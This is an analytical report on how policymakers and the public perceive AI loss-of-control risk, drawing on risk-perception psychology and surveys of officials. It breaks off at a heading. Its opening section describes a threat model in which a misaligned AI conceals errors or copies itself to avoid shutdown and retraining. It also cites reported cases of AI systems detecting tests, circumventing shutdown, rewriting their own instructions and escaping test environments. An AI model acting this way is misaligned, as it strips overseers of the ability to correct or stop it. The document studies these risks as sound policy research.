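# Why AI loss-of-control scenarios often fail to register as risks with nontechnical policymakers

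## Loss-of-control scenarios and how researchers measure perceived risk

AI loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, with possibly catastrophic results. Most accounts of how it could happen start from misalignment, in which a system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended. Some AI researchers have warned governments about loss of control for years, but politicians and officials without technical training have often given the warnings little weight. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, says that people in AI policy often regard loss of control as speculative and close to science fiction.

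Psychologists have studied since the 1970s why some dangers alarm people and others do not, and two of their methods are relevant here. One is a survey in which people rate many hazards, which researchers then place on a common map. The other is an interview that compares how experts and laypeople think a danger works. Neither method was designed for AI, and the rating survey has serious critics. Still, the two methods give fairly definite predictions about how people will react to a warning about loss of control, the obvious one being that they will be alarmed.

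### What the scenarios claim

The scenarios differ in detail, but most of them run through something like these six steps:

1. Developers train an AI system by rewarding good results. They do not write its goals in by hand, and they have no reliable way to read those goals off from its internal workings.
2. The system acquires a goal that produces good results during training but differs from the one its developers had in mind.
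3. Because the system is useful, its owners let it run programs, use accounts, spend money and work for long stretches with little supervision.
4. In some new situation the acquired goal and the intended goal come apart. A shutdown or a round of retraining would get in the way of the acquired goal, so the system acts to prevent both, for instance by concealing errors or copying itself elsewhere.
5. The people in charge notice too late, or they notice in time and find that their means of correction no longer work.
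6. The system carries on at large scale, and nobody can undo the harm.

A listener may reject the argument at any step. The first three steps describe ordinary commercial practice or something close to it, and a person may accept them all and still find the fourth absurd. The evidence is also uneven across the steps. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collected cases from experiments and real deployments in which AI systems changed their behavior when they detected a test, circumvented shutdown mechanisms to finish a task, or rewrote their own standing instructions to preserve a goal. These cases bear on steps 2, 4 and 5. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues still call full loss of control hypothetical, and they expect it to emerge gradually, if at all.

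Definitions of loss of control vary. The same paper defines it as a state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorized limits that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, uses a broader definition. According to the paper's summary, the bill covers a system that behaves contrary to human instruction, operates beyond its intended scope or pursues goals its designers did not intend, whether or not people can still stop it.

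*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes even writers who discuss the subject at length for seldom explaining what control is. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, people can closely control an AI system and still lose control of something they care about, such as a food supply, and they can lose it to software far below superhuman ability. Chin and colleagues think this has been possible for a long time. Differences in definition matter for anyone who surveys officials, because one respondent may take "loss of control" to mean a chatbot ignoring an instruction while another takes it to mean the end of human government.

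### The psychometric paradigm

By the 1970s, the public plainly feared some technologies, above all nuclear power, much more than the death statistics seemed to warrant. In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues investigated what else people were responding to. They asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands about thirty activities and technologies, from bicycles and food coloring to handguns and nuclear power. Some participants judged each item's risk of death and others its benefit to society. Everyone then judged whether the present level of risk was acceptable and rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine scales. Having people rate many hazards on many scales, then looking for a few dimensions that underlie the ratings, became known as the psychometric paradigm.

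Ratings on different scales are often correlated. For example, people who call a hazard new also tend to call it poorly understood. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that would reproduce all the correlations among the scales. This table illustrates the idea with invented ratings.

| Hazard (invented ratings, 1 to 7) | Dreaded | Kills many at once | New | Unknown to those exposed |
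|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A new food additive | 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Failure of a large dam | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Loss of control of an AI system | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

In the table, dread and mass death have a correlation of 0.92, as do newness and ignorance. Correlations between columns from different pairs range from −0.38 to 0.38 and average zero. Two dimensions are therefore enough to reproduce all four columns. Averaging each pair gives cycling 1.5 on both dimensions, the additive 1.5 for dread and 6.5 for unfamiliarity, the dam 6.5 for dread and 1.5 for unfamiliarity, and the AI system 6.5 on both. A real factor analysis uses weights estimated from the data instead of a plain average.

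Fischhoff and colleagues found two factors in the ratings they collected. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), an article in *Science*, presented the scheme in the form most people now encounter. Hazards score high on the dread factor if people see them as uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and high on the unknown factor if people see them as new, unobservable and poorly understood.

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the original study in August 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. The ranking of the thirty items by perceived risk had hardly changed in 35 years (a rank correlation of 0.83). Two factors again explained most of the variation in the ratings, but their makeup had changed. The next table gives the loadings from both studies, which show how strongly each scale is associated with a factor, from −1 to 1.

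| Scale (meaning of a 7) | 1978, unknown | 1978, dread | 2013, unknown | 2013, dread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Harm comes late | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Not known to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Not known to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Old and familiar | −0.87 | 0.14 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
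| Kills many at once | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Certain to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

The controllability row shows that a lack of control grouped with the unknown factor in 1978 and with dread in 2013. Fox-Glassman and Weber point out that neither sample was large enough for a formal comparison, but other data also suggest that controllability does not consistently belong to one factor. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) reports factor analyses of US ratings of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Dread, catastrophe and fatality always clustered together, as did the two scales for ignorance. For two of the four subjects, however, uncontrollability and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor. This instability makes the method awkward to apply to loss-of-control scenarios, which are defined by a lack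 of control.

"Control" also means different things on the control scale and in the AI scenarios. On the scale, respondents rate whether people exposed to a hazard can avoid death through their own skill or diligence, as skiers can to some extent but airline passengers cannot. The AI scenarios concern whether developers, companies and governments can still correct a system. An official could reasonably rate AI as uncontrollable for the individual and still assume that someone in authority can shut it down.

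The two-factor model looks even weaker when more hazards are included. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence, from several thousand people. One dominant component, made up mostly of dread and fatality, correlated at 0.82 with how risky people judged an item. The second component explained only slightly more of the variation than the third, fourth or fifth, and the scales for newness and for ignorance among those exposed were associated with the dominant component at least as strongly as with the second. Together, the nine scales accounted for about 82 percent of the variation in average riskiness, so the questions researchers chose in the 1970s seem to have been good ones, even if two factors oversimplify the answers.

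The 82 percent figure describes averaged ratings. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007) points out that most studies average the ratings over participants before the analysis, which hides disagreement among people and inflates the apparent strength of the relationships. Lennart Sjöberg, a long-standing critic, argues in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* that the model leaves most of the variance in perceived risk unexplained, that novelty matters little and that the standard question measures dread badly. A hazard's place on the map predicts fairly well how a large group will rank it against other hazards, but is a much weaker guide to what one committee chair will think.

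### Mental-models interviewing

Researchers study people's mental models to learn what they imagine when they rate a risk 6 out of 7 for dread, since the rating alone does not show this. A mental model is a person's working picture of how something happens and what could prevent it. *Risk Communication*, a 2002 handbook by Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, sets out a procedure for identifying these models and writing messages that fit them. The procedure's guiding rule, from the chapter *Our Mental Models Approach*, is to concentrate on what people need to know and do not already know.

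The procedure has five stages. Researchers first work with specialists to draw an influence diagram, a chart whose arrows show which factors affect which outcomes. They then hold open-ended interviews in which members of the intended audience explain the hazard in their own words, since specific questions could plant ideas. Next, they give a questionnaire to a larger sample to learn how common each gap or false belief is. They use the results to draft a message, and finally they test and revise it. For loss of control, the diagram would connect training methods, the goals a system has acquired, the permissions its owner grants and how shutdown procedures work. Interviewers might then find an official who believes the danger requires a conscious machine, or one who has never considered why a shutdown might fail.

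Explaining a risk clearly may not be enough, partly because people overestimate how well they understand one another. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, in Issues in Science and Technology, emphasizes this problem and notes that it grows as people's backgrounds diverge. Bostrom and colleagues (1994), in *What Do People Know About Global Climate-Change*, interviewed laypeople and found that they regarded global warming as bad and highly likely. Many thought it had already begun, yet they tended to confuse the greenhouse effect with the thinning of the ozone layer. In a follow-up survey of two well-educated groups, Read, Bostrom and colleagues (1994), in *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?*, found a poor grasp of the central role of carbon dioxide. These respondents were concerned about warming but misunderstood its cause, and someone who thinks it comes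 from a hole in the ozone layer may support a ban on spray cans and see no point in a tax on coal.

A small New Zealand study comes closer to a government setting. For *Differences in perceived sources of uncertainty in natural hazards science advice* (2024), interviewers asked 31 people where uncertainty about natural hazards comes from and had them arrange their answers on a large sheet. Scientists talked more about formal models of risk and likelihood, while laypeople talked more about control and safety. The participants included policy analysts, planners and emergency managers, many of them in a middle group with some scientific background. With about ten people per group, the result is suggestive at best, but it raises the possibility that a briefing built around probabilities doesn't address its audience's concerns.

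The evidence that messages built this way work better is encouraging but thin. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review of studies published up to early 2014, found more than a hundred papers that used the approach. Only twelve of them tested a finished message against a control, and only five of those reported assigning participants at random. All twelve found some benefit, most often in what readers knew afterward. But greater knowledge does not necessarily change votes or budgets, and only four of the twelve tested the message on the people it was meant for.

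### Distance and availability

Rating surveys and interviews both focus on the hazard and what people believe about it. Siegrist and Árvai (2020), in *Risk Perception*, a review of forty years of research, treat mental shortcuts as a separate topic from the characteristics of hazards and of the people who judge them. Two ideas about how people think about remote or unfamiliar events often come up in discussions of AI risk.

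Psychological distance is how far off something feels in time, place, social relation or likelihood. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman built a theory on the observation that people think about distant things more abstractly. For example, people may think of a house move in five years as "a fresh start" but think about boxes and vans when the move is next week. Loss of control is distant in all four ways to someone who hears of it as a future event with no location, no identifiable victims and a disputed probability. This distance does not necessarily make the person care less, because abstract thought also draws attention to principles and large stakes, which might favor a warning about humanity's future over one about a software fault. Experiments are needed to determine whether distance lowers concern about AI.

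In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described availability, the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. The 2013 ratings seem to show this effect. On a 7-point scale, participants rated private aviation, handguns, mountain climbing and skiing between 1.4 and 2 points closer to "kills many at once" than participants had in 1978. Fox-Glassman and Weber note that an airliner had crashed at San Francisco a month before they collected their data, that a gunman in Florida had killed several people in late July, and that two deadly avalanches had drawn wide coverage in the preceding year and a half. They offer this explanation as a guess. If they are right, people are less likely to take a hazard seriously when they remember no disaster like it, however good the argument for doing so.

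### Four senses of "registering", and a puzzle

The claim that a risk does not register with policymakers can mean that they have not heard of it, that they find it implausible, that they do not worry about it, or that they give it no priority and do nothing. People often confuse these four meanings. In April 2025, members of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology observed that policymakers lacked a general awareness of what AI loss of control is, and the institute reported that two simulated crises confirmed this. Such exercises can show how participants respond to a scripted scenario, but not how common this lack of awareness is. Five months later, two senators wrote the concept into a bill, so they had evidently heard of it and had taken some action. Measuring lawmakers' own views requires separate evidence of whether they know about the risk, find it plausible, worry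 about it, and give it priority.

People don't always want the things they consider riskiest to be made safer. Handguns had the highest perceived risk of all thirty items in the 2013 study, at 77 on a scale where each participant gave the least risky item a 10. Yet the average answer to whether handguns should be safer was close to "acceptable as they are". Motor vehicles scored 50, but participants who had judged the risks wanted them to be about eight times safer. In 1978, people generally wanted the items they thought riskiest to be made safer. By 2013, that relationship was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

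The psychometric paradigm is usually read as predicting that people see the most risk in hazards that are both dreaded and unknown, as nuclear power was rated in 1978. Loss of control of AI seems to fit that description almost by definition, since it is uncontrollable, potentially fatal to very many people, new, and poorly understood even by specialists. If officials have not been alarmed, either something outside the paradigm is reducing their concern or the prediction is wrong.

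It may well be wrong, or half wrong. In the 1978 ratings only dread and severity tracked perceived risk closely; newness had almost no relation to it (a correlation of 0.05). And the 2013 data point the opposite way from the usual reading. Fox-Glassman and Weber predicted perceived risk from each item's position on the two factors and got, in effect,

perceived risk = 35.3 + 4.36 × dread − 4.48 × unknown.

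The minus sign is surprising because it means that, among equally dreaded hazards, people judged the better-known ones riskier. The equation predicts a score of 53 for a hazard two units above average on dread and two below average on the unknown factor. For an equally dreaded hazard two units above average on the unknown factor, it predicts 35.1, almost exactly the score of an average item. If this equation holds, a hazard as unfamiliar as it is dreaded would cause no special alarm, and its failure to register as a risk would need little further explanation.

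Applying this equation to AI would mean extrapolating well beyond its data. Only 33 people supplied the risk ratings, and all thirty items were familiar hazards. On the scale for scientific knowledge, where 1 means that science knows the risk precisely and 7 that it does not know it, every item scored between 1.9 and 3.2. None resembled a danger whose mechanism experts still dispute. When the same researchers entered the nine scales separately, newness predicted higher perceived risk and ignorance among those exposed predicted lower perceived risk, but the two scales overlap so heavily that thirty items can hardly separate their effects. People's ratings of AI hazards are a better guide than extrapolation from familiar items such as power mowers.

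Suppose, though, that something does hold the alarm down. Three suspects come up repeatedly, and all of them are hypotheses.

The first is abstractness. If loss of control fails to register because it sounds remote and general, a concrete account of the same danger should raise more concern than an abstract one. Hussain and colleagues found that the concreteness of a word correlated with how risky people judged the thing it names, but they reported only the size of the correlations, about 0.25 on average, and not whether concrete things seemed riskier or safer.

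People tend to judge a risk by how easily they can recall examples of it, and loss of control has no precedent to recall. If this explains the lack of concern, a publicized incident should raise concern more than a better argument would, and the concern should fade as people forget the incident.

The third possible cause is agentic framing, which means describing an AI system as something that wants, plans or deceives, instead of as a tool that malfunctions. This framing is hard to avoid, and even a careful account of the scenario's fourth step uses verbs like "conceal". Such language may remind practical-minded officials of film robots and lead them to stop listening. But it may just as easily frighten them more, as an adversary with a plan can be more frightening than a faulty machine. It could also do both, making the scenario less believable to most listeners but more alarming to those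 who believe it. A survey that measured only worry would hide these opposing effects by averaging them together.

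## What officials say about losing control of AI when surveyed

Researchers have surveyed officials about AI several times but have rarely asked them about losing control of it. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes a survey emailed to 7,355 US state legislators in December 2021, which 129 offices (about 2%) answered. The questions covered AI's benefits and risks in general, ethics versus innovation, and regulation. In the UK, a YouGov poll for Appraise, *MP survey 2023* (2023), found that 44% of members of Parliament felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society.

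Two other surveys are more relevant. One reached about a thousand local politicians but had no question about loss of control. The other had a direct question about it, but most of its respondents already worked on AI policy.

### Local elected officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The nonprofit CivicPulse drew a random sample for each. In spring 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 524 officials completed the first survey. A separate sample of 504 answered the same questions in May and June 2023.

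These respondents resemble nontechnical policymakers about as closely as those in any survey so far. More than half said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

The officials predicted how AI would change seventeen things between 2025 and 2050, from local jobs to the strength of US democracy. To keep the survey short, each person saw a random ten, so each percentage is based on roughly half to three quarters of the sample. The table shows the main societal harms they expected, combining both years of the survey.

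| Expected effect of AI, 2025–2050 | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| More surveillance | 83% |
| More misinformation | 69% |
| Worse data privacy and security | 64% |
| More political polarization | 59% |
| Higher probability of a great power war | 56% |
| Weaker US democracy | 53% |
| More international conflicts | 49% |
| Fewer local jobs | 48% |

Hatz and colleagues included neither loss of control nor human extinction among the seventeen items, so neither has a rank in this table. They acknowledge that the list reflects their own priorities and may miss concerns that officials hold. The item closest to a catastrophe is war between great powers, which ranked fifth. That is fairly high for an event few of these officials would ever have to deal with. However, war is a familiar danger with human culprits and many precedents, and officials can expect AI to make it more probable without thinking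 it likely.

Officials also answered "don't know" most often on the two war items, 26% for international conflicts and 24% for great power war. About a fifth gave that answer for inequality, bias and the US economy. (This conflicts with the paper's methods section, which lists the war and economy items among those with no "don't know" option.) Hatz and colleagues point out that most policymakers have no training in forecasting, so some of this uncertainty may reflect the difficulty of the task. The answers don't look much like dismissal, since 56% expected a greater chance of great power war and 24% did not know, which leaves at most a fifth who thought AI would reduce the chance or leave it unchanged.

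One survey wave came before ChatGPT's release and the other after, which allows a rough comparison. Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in any of the seventeen expectations. But over the same year, the share of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, with increases from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the United States up to 2100 also rose, from 35% to 55%, while the share expecting a positive effect fell from 37% to 22%.

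Taken at face value, these numbers mean that officials came to want action on AI without becoming more worried about any particular harm. That would count against the assumption that perceived risk has to rise before support for policy does. But the finding of no change depends on how "don't know" answers are handled. The main analysis counted them as neutral. When Hatz and colleagues instead treated them as missing and estimated them statistically, the 2023 sample scored significantly higher on a combined index of misinformation, conflicts and great power war, and significantly lower on the expected benefits. The two waves also sampled different people, and AI developments other than ChatGPT during those twelve months may have affected the answers.

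The survey also included a small experiment on psychological distance. Before the question about 2100, a randomly chosen group of officials read a prompt asking them to think about children born in their community today, some of whom might still be alive in that year. If officials were less concerned about 2100 because it is far away, the prompt should have made them more worried. Instead, those who read it answered 0.12 points more positively on average, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The 95% confidence interval was −0.03 to 0.27, so the true effect could be zero. This is a weak test of whether distance in time reduces concern, because the prompt was two sentences long and mentioned no danger, but it is one of the few experiments of this kind on elected officials.

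Hatz and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to state or federal policymakers. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker concerned with catastrophic risks, paid for the data collection.

### National security practitioners in 2026

In April 2025, a working group of the Institute for Security and Technology described policymakers as largely unaware of loss of control. A year later, the institute asked officials about it directly. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the institute's survey of 111 people, conducted between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and senior staff of the National Security Council. Only 17% of those with government experience, about sixteen people,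 had worked in or for Congress, a figure that includes staff as well as members.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited a convenience sample by sending 350 invitations through professional networks, asking participants to suggest others, and offering $150 for completing the survey. About 93% of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities as part of their job. The researchers warn that this sample probably overrepresents people who think AI is an important issue. The survey is therefore not a poll of nontechnical legislators, and the researchers do not present it as one. Funding came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a prohibition on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. A funder's known position may affect which questions are asked and who replies,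 though it does not make the answers false.

Respondents estimated the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% put the probability at 10% or higher. A quarter of respondents answered 15% or less, and another quarter answered 75% or more. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the answers clustered toward both ends, so few respondents gave an answer near the median.

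The Institute for Security and Technology misreported this result in its own publicity. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), presented the median probability of 33% as the share of respondents who expected the event. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili described respondents as "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, according to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A median of one in three does not amount to confidence, but it is far higher than one would expect from people who considered the idea science fiction.

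It is harder to know what respondents thought they were estimating. The full survey report describes the event as AI operating outside human control, while the press release adds that there would be no way to regain it. An AI agent that escaped a test environment for an afternoon might fit the first description but not the second. Respondents' written comments also varied. Several worried less about a sudden failure than about a slow erosion of oversight, as organizations hand work to AI, drop their backups and let human skills decay. Others rated a true loss of control as improbable, or argued that people can still manage a system that has no volition. That last argument holds only if the danger requires a machine with a will of its own, and the scenario described earlier does not require one.

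### The chance of a catastrophe, and how much is acceptable

The same people gave much lower figures when asked about deaths. Asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than ten million people before 2050, 26% chose a probability of at least 10%, and 40% chose at least 5%, according to the press release. Most answers fell between 1% and just under 5%. A majority put the chance of extinction within fifty years below 1%.

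These answers imply something about how bad respondents expect loss of control to be. Take someone who gives a 33% chance of losing control within ten years and a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050. Even if every catastrophe this person imagines began with a loss of control, the chance of a catastrophe once control is lost could be at most

0.05 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 0.15,

or roughly one in seven. The calculation joins typical answers to two questions and may not describe any actual respondent. But it suggests that many of them imagine an AI system outside human control as a serious problem that most people survive. Researchers who warn about loss of control often have something much worse in mind, and a listener can accept their probability without accepting their stakes.

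Respondents chose the highest probability of catastrophe that society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leadership in AI. The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%. Another 26% set it at 5% or more, including 12% who would accept a 20% chance or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit. In the survey's most publicized result, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that 61% estimated the risk to be at or above their own limit.

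The 61% represents 34 people, because only 56 of the 111 respondents gave usable answers to both questions. Of those 34, 25 placed the risk in a higher range than their limit and nine placed it in the same range. The other 22 respondents placed it lower. Fewer than half of the 56 therefore clearly thought the danger exceeded what they would accept, although one of the report's headings states that most did. Even if the 56 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. The comparison also covers any catastrophe caused by AI, including one in which terrorists use it to design a pathogen, so it doesn't measure concern about loss of control in particular.

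### A high probability and a lower rank

Respondents also ranked the top three threats AI poses to US national security. Among them, 72% included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. The option closest to loss of control, humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems, was chosen by 39%, the same share as security vulnerabilities in the AI systems themselves.

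Although 87% of respondents gave loss of control at least a 10% chance, only 39% ranked ceding agency among the top three threats. At least 48% therefore did the first without doing the second, though this figure is approximate because the number of valid answers varies a little between questions. In the four senses of registering, these people had heard of the risk and found it plausible, but they put other threats first.

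Their position could be consistent, since someone may expect to lose control of AI but think the consequences will be tolerable, as the catastrophe estimates suggest. Respondents could also choose only three threats, and a person can be very worried about the one they rank fourth. National security officials spend their careers thinking about adversaries, so a question about threats to national security may bring adversaries to mind first. The wording of the options could also matter, since "gradually ceding agency" describes a slow drift and would not suit a respondent who feared an AI system that resists being shut down. All participants saw the options in the same order, which may have favored those near the top.

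The survey's section on military uses suggests that officials' concern about losing control depends a good deal on how the risk is described. The leading concern there was AI speeding up operational decisions beyond human commanders' ability to control them, which 62% placed in their top three. Fully autonomous lethal systems that act without human authorization had the second-highest average score. Both concerns are about people losing control of what machines do, yet in this section they ranked above adversaries using AI to erode US technological superiority. One possible reason is that command and control is a practical matter for these officials, with known procedures and failure modes, whereas ceding agency to AI is an abstraction. The two questions differ in too many other ways to confirm this, since the military options involve weapons and immediate deaths. The result is still evidence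 against the idea that these officials have no interest in control.

### The gap between judgment and action

In the foreword to the survey report, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, argue that practitioners have already judged AI's risks, and largely correctly. But they say this has not been enough to get the institutions that would have to act to do so. They call this "gap between judgment and action" the finding that underlies all the others.

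When asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% of respondents named the speed of response and 48% named legal and regulatory frameworks. In written comments, respondents described loss of control as underrated and complained that the government has no threshold or process for turning a warning sign into a decision. Forty-two respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts, also considered whether operators could regain control of an AI agent that exceeded its limits. Nearly half said it depends entirely on how the operators have implemented the system, about a quarter were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and none were highly confident.

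The Institute for Security and Technology describes a second gap, between what people will write anonymously and what they will advocate in public. According to its press release, respondents strongly agreed that mandatory regulation is necessary, but this has not led to broad public calls for it. The evidence for this agreement is limited to the same 42 people and to cybersecurity risks from AI, for which 93% favored some regulatory standard but disagreed about its form.

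The survey recorded opinions, not conduct, so it cannot show how large the gap is. The results don't show whether a respondent who gave loss of control a 50% chance had ever written a memo about it, asked for money to study it or raised it with a superior. Shanahan and Reiner are drawing on their knowledge of government as well as on the data. They may be right, and the reasons could have more to do with institutions than with how anyone perceives the risk. The survey closed shortly before several widely reported incidents in which AI systems broke out of their test environments, and Tkeshelashvili thought these would have changed the answers.

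Part of the gap may come from officials' own judgments. When respondents weighed the speed of AI development against safety, 38% chose a balanced approach, 29% favored speed and 32% favored safety (12% strongly). So although the median respondent saw a one-in-three chance of AI operating outside human control, most did not favor putting safety ahead of speed. Support was much stronger for restrictions on particular uses. Some 96% wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, 89% opposed autonomous AI control of nuclear command systems, and 70% opposed letting AI initiate military actions that could escalate a conflict between states. Only 10% wanted developers to prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind that most loss-of-control scenarios involve.

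## How people rate AI hazards on scales of dread and familiarity

None of these surveys had officials rate AI on the scales psychologists use for dread and newness. The closest evidence comes from the German public and Italian workers, supplemented by polls of Americans. In these studies, laypeople take loss of control more seriously than academic AI experts do, but few mention it unless asked.

### Seventy-one scenarios in Germany

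*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared answers from 1,100 members of the German public (1,110 according to the abstract) with those from 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany. *AI & Society* published the peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, in April 2026, but the answers date from 2024 or earlier. About half of the academics called themselves experts or recognized authorities, and most of the rest said they were well informed.

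Each participant saw a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI will do or be in ten years. They rated each one on six-point scales for how likely it was, how risky for them personally, how useful and how positive overall. The researchers dropped a further question about risk to society because its answers correlated so closely with those on personal risk. They converted all ratings to a scale from −100 to 100. A likelihood score of 18 therefore means that the average answer leaned slightly toward "will happen", not that participants saw an 18% chance.

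The table shows the scenarios closest to loss of control, with criminal misuse for comparison.

| "In 10 years, AI ..." | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts | Risk, public | Risk, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | 34 | 57 | 53 | 50 |
| can recreate itself | 21 | 12 | 52 | 60 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 |
| has its own consciousness | −11 | −52 | 51 | 27 |
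| considers humans as a threat | −12 | −47 | 39 | 23 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 |
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 91 | 68 | 78 |
| Average of all 71 scenarios | 13 | 25 | 35 | 19 |

Each person rated only 15 of the 71 scenarios, so each scenario has ratings from about 230 members of the public and 25 experts. The expert averages are rough, but some of the gaps between the two groups are very large. Experts considered the destruction of humanity the least likely scenario, while the public thought it more likely than AI creating many jobs, which scored −31.

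The experts' likelihood ratings fell with each step of the loss-of-control scenario, like those of a listener who accepts the early steps and rejects the later ones. They expected AI to make independent decisions and leaned slightly toward thinking it could recreate itself, which they rated riskier than the public did. They doubted that people would lose control of AI and almost ruled out the destruction of humanity. The public's ratings fell much less before the final step.

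Both groups in the table rated uncontrollable AI as likelier than conscious AI, and likelier than AI that considers humans a threat. Anyone who believed that losing control required a conscious or hostile machine could not consistently answer this way, so at least some people seem to think AI could become uncontrollable without malice. But the statements were only a few words long, and a respondent could have read "can no longer be controlled" as a description of social media feeds.

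### Very risky, very unlikely and low on the list

A person can think a plane crash would be very dangerous but also very unlikely. The German survey asked about risk and likelihood separately, and found no significant correlation between the two ratings across the 71 scenarios (0.15 for the public and 0.04 for experts).

The public rated uncontrollable AI the eighth riskiest of the 71 scenarios. Criminal misuse came first, followed by AI supervising people's private lives and AI determining warfare. The destruction of humanity came only 28th, with a risk score of 42.3, almost the same as the 42.1 for AI deciding who gets an important loan.

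That result is strange if the scale measures how bad an outcome would be. People may have rated the risk lower because they did not expect it to happen, even though they rated likelihood separately. They may also have found the statement too silly to answer seriously. Careless answers could also have played a part, because they pull every average toward the midpoint. The public's average overall verdict on the destruction of humanity was −43 and the experts' was −81, where −100 is the most negative answer possible. Brauner and colleagues excluded 254 of the original 1,354 members of the public for incomplete or low-quality answers. They interpret the experts' wider range of ratings as more nuanced judgment, but some of the difference could be that experts paid more attention.

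Officials often rank threats with a grid that scores each one on likelihood and severity and sometimes multiplies the two scores. If an official multiplied the German averages, converted back to the original scales from 1 to 6, criminal misuse would score 27 out of 36 using the public's ratings and 31 using the experts'. Loss of control would score 19 and 13, and the destruction of humanity 14 and 7.

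This arithmetic is crude, since the ratings are not probabilities and the risk question was about personal risk. But it shows how a grid of this kind limits the weight given to catastrophes. On a six-point scale, the worst possible outcome counts for at most six times as much as the mildest. A calculation of expected deaths has no such limit, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people counts as much as the certain death of eight million. Two officials could agree completely about how likely and how deadly a loss of control would be, and the one using expected deaths could still rank it near the top of the list while the one using the grid ranked it near the bottom.

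The ten-year window also matters, because someone who expects people to lose control of AI in twenty years should rate the scenario as unlikely, and the survey would record that answer as doubt.

### Benefits count for more than risks

Brauner and colleagues also examined how people's ratings of risk and benefit related to their overall verdict on AI. They averaged each person's ratings across the scenarios that person saw and fitted an equation to each group. On the scale from −100 to 100, the results were

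public: overall value = −3.6 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

experts: overall value = −10.1 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit.

Benefit therefore counted about twice as much as risk in the public's verdicts and three times as much in the experts'. For someone who gave AI 40 points for risk and 40 for benefit, the public's equation predicts a verdict of about +10 and the experts' equation about +7. The equations explained 82% of the variation in the public's verdicts and 55% of the variation in the experts'.

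If officials weigh risks and benefits similarly, one who expects large benefits from AI could accept every claim in a warning about its risks and still favor rapid development. The national security practitioners may have reasoned this way when they mostly declined to put safety ahead of speed.

The equations describe who holds which opinions, but they do not show what would change them. Among the public, people who saw more risk tended to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among experts). All three ratings may partly express a general liking or dislike of AI. If so, a warning that made people like AI less could also lower the benefits they expect from it, and the warning would then have a larger effect than the weight on risk suggests.

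### Unfamiliar, but not rated especially risky

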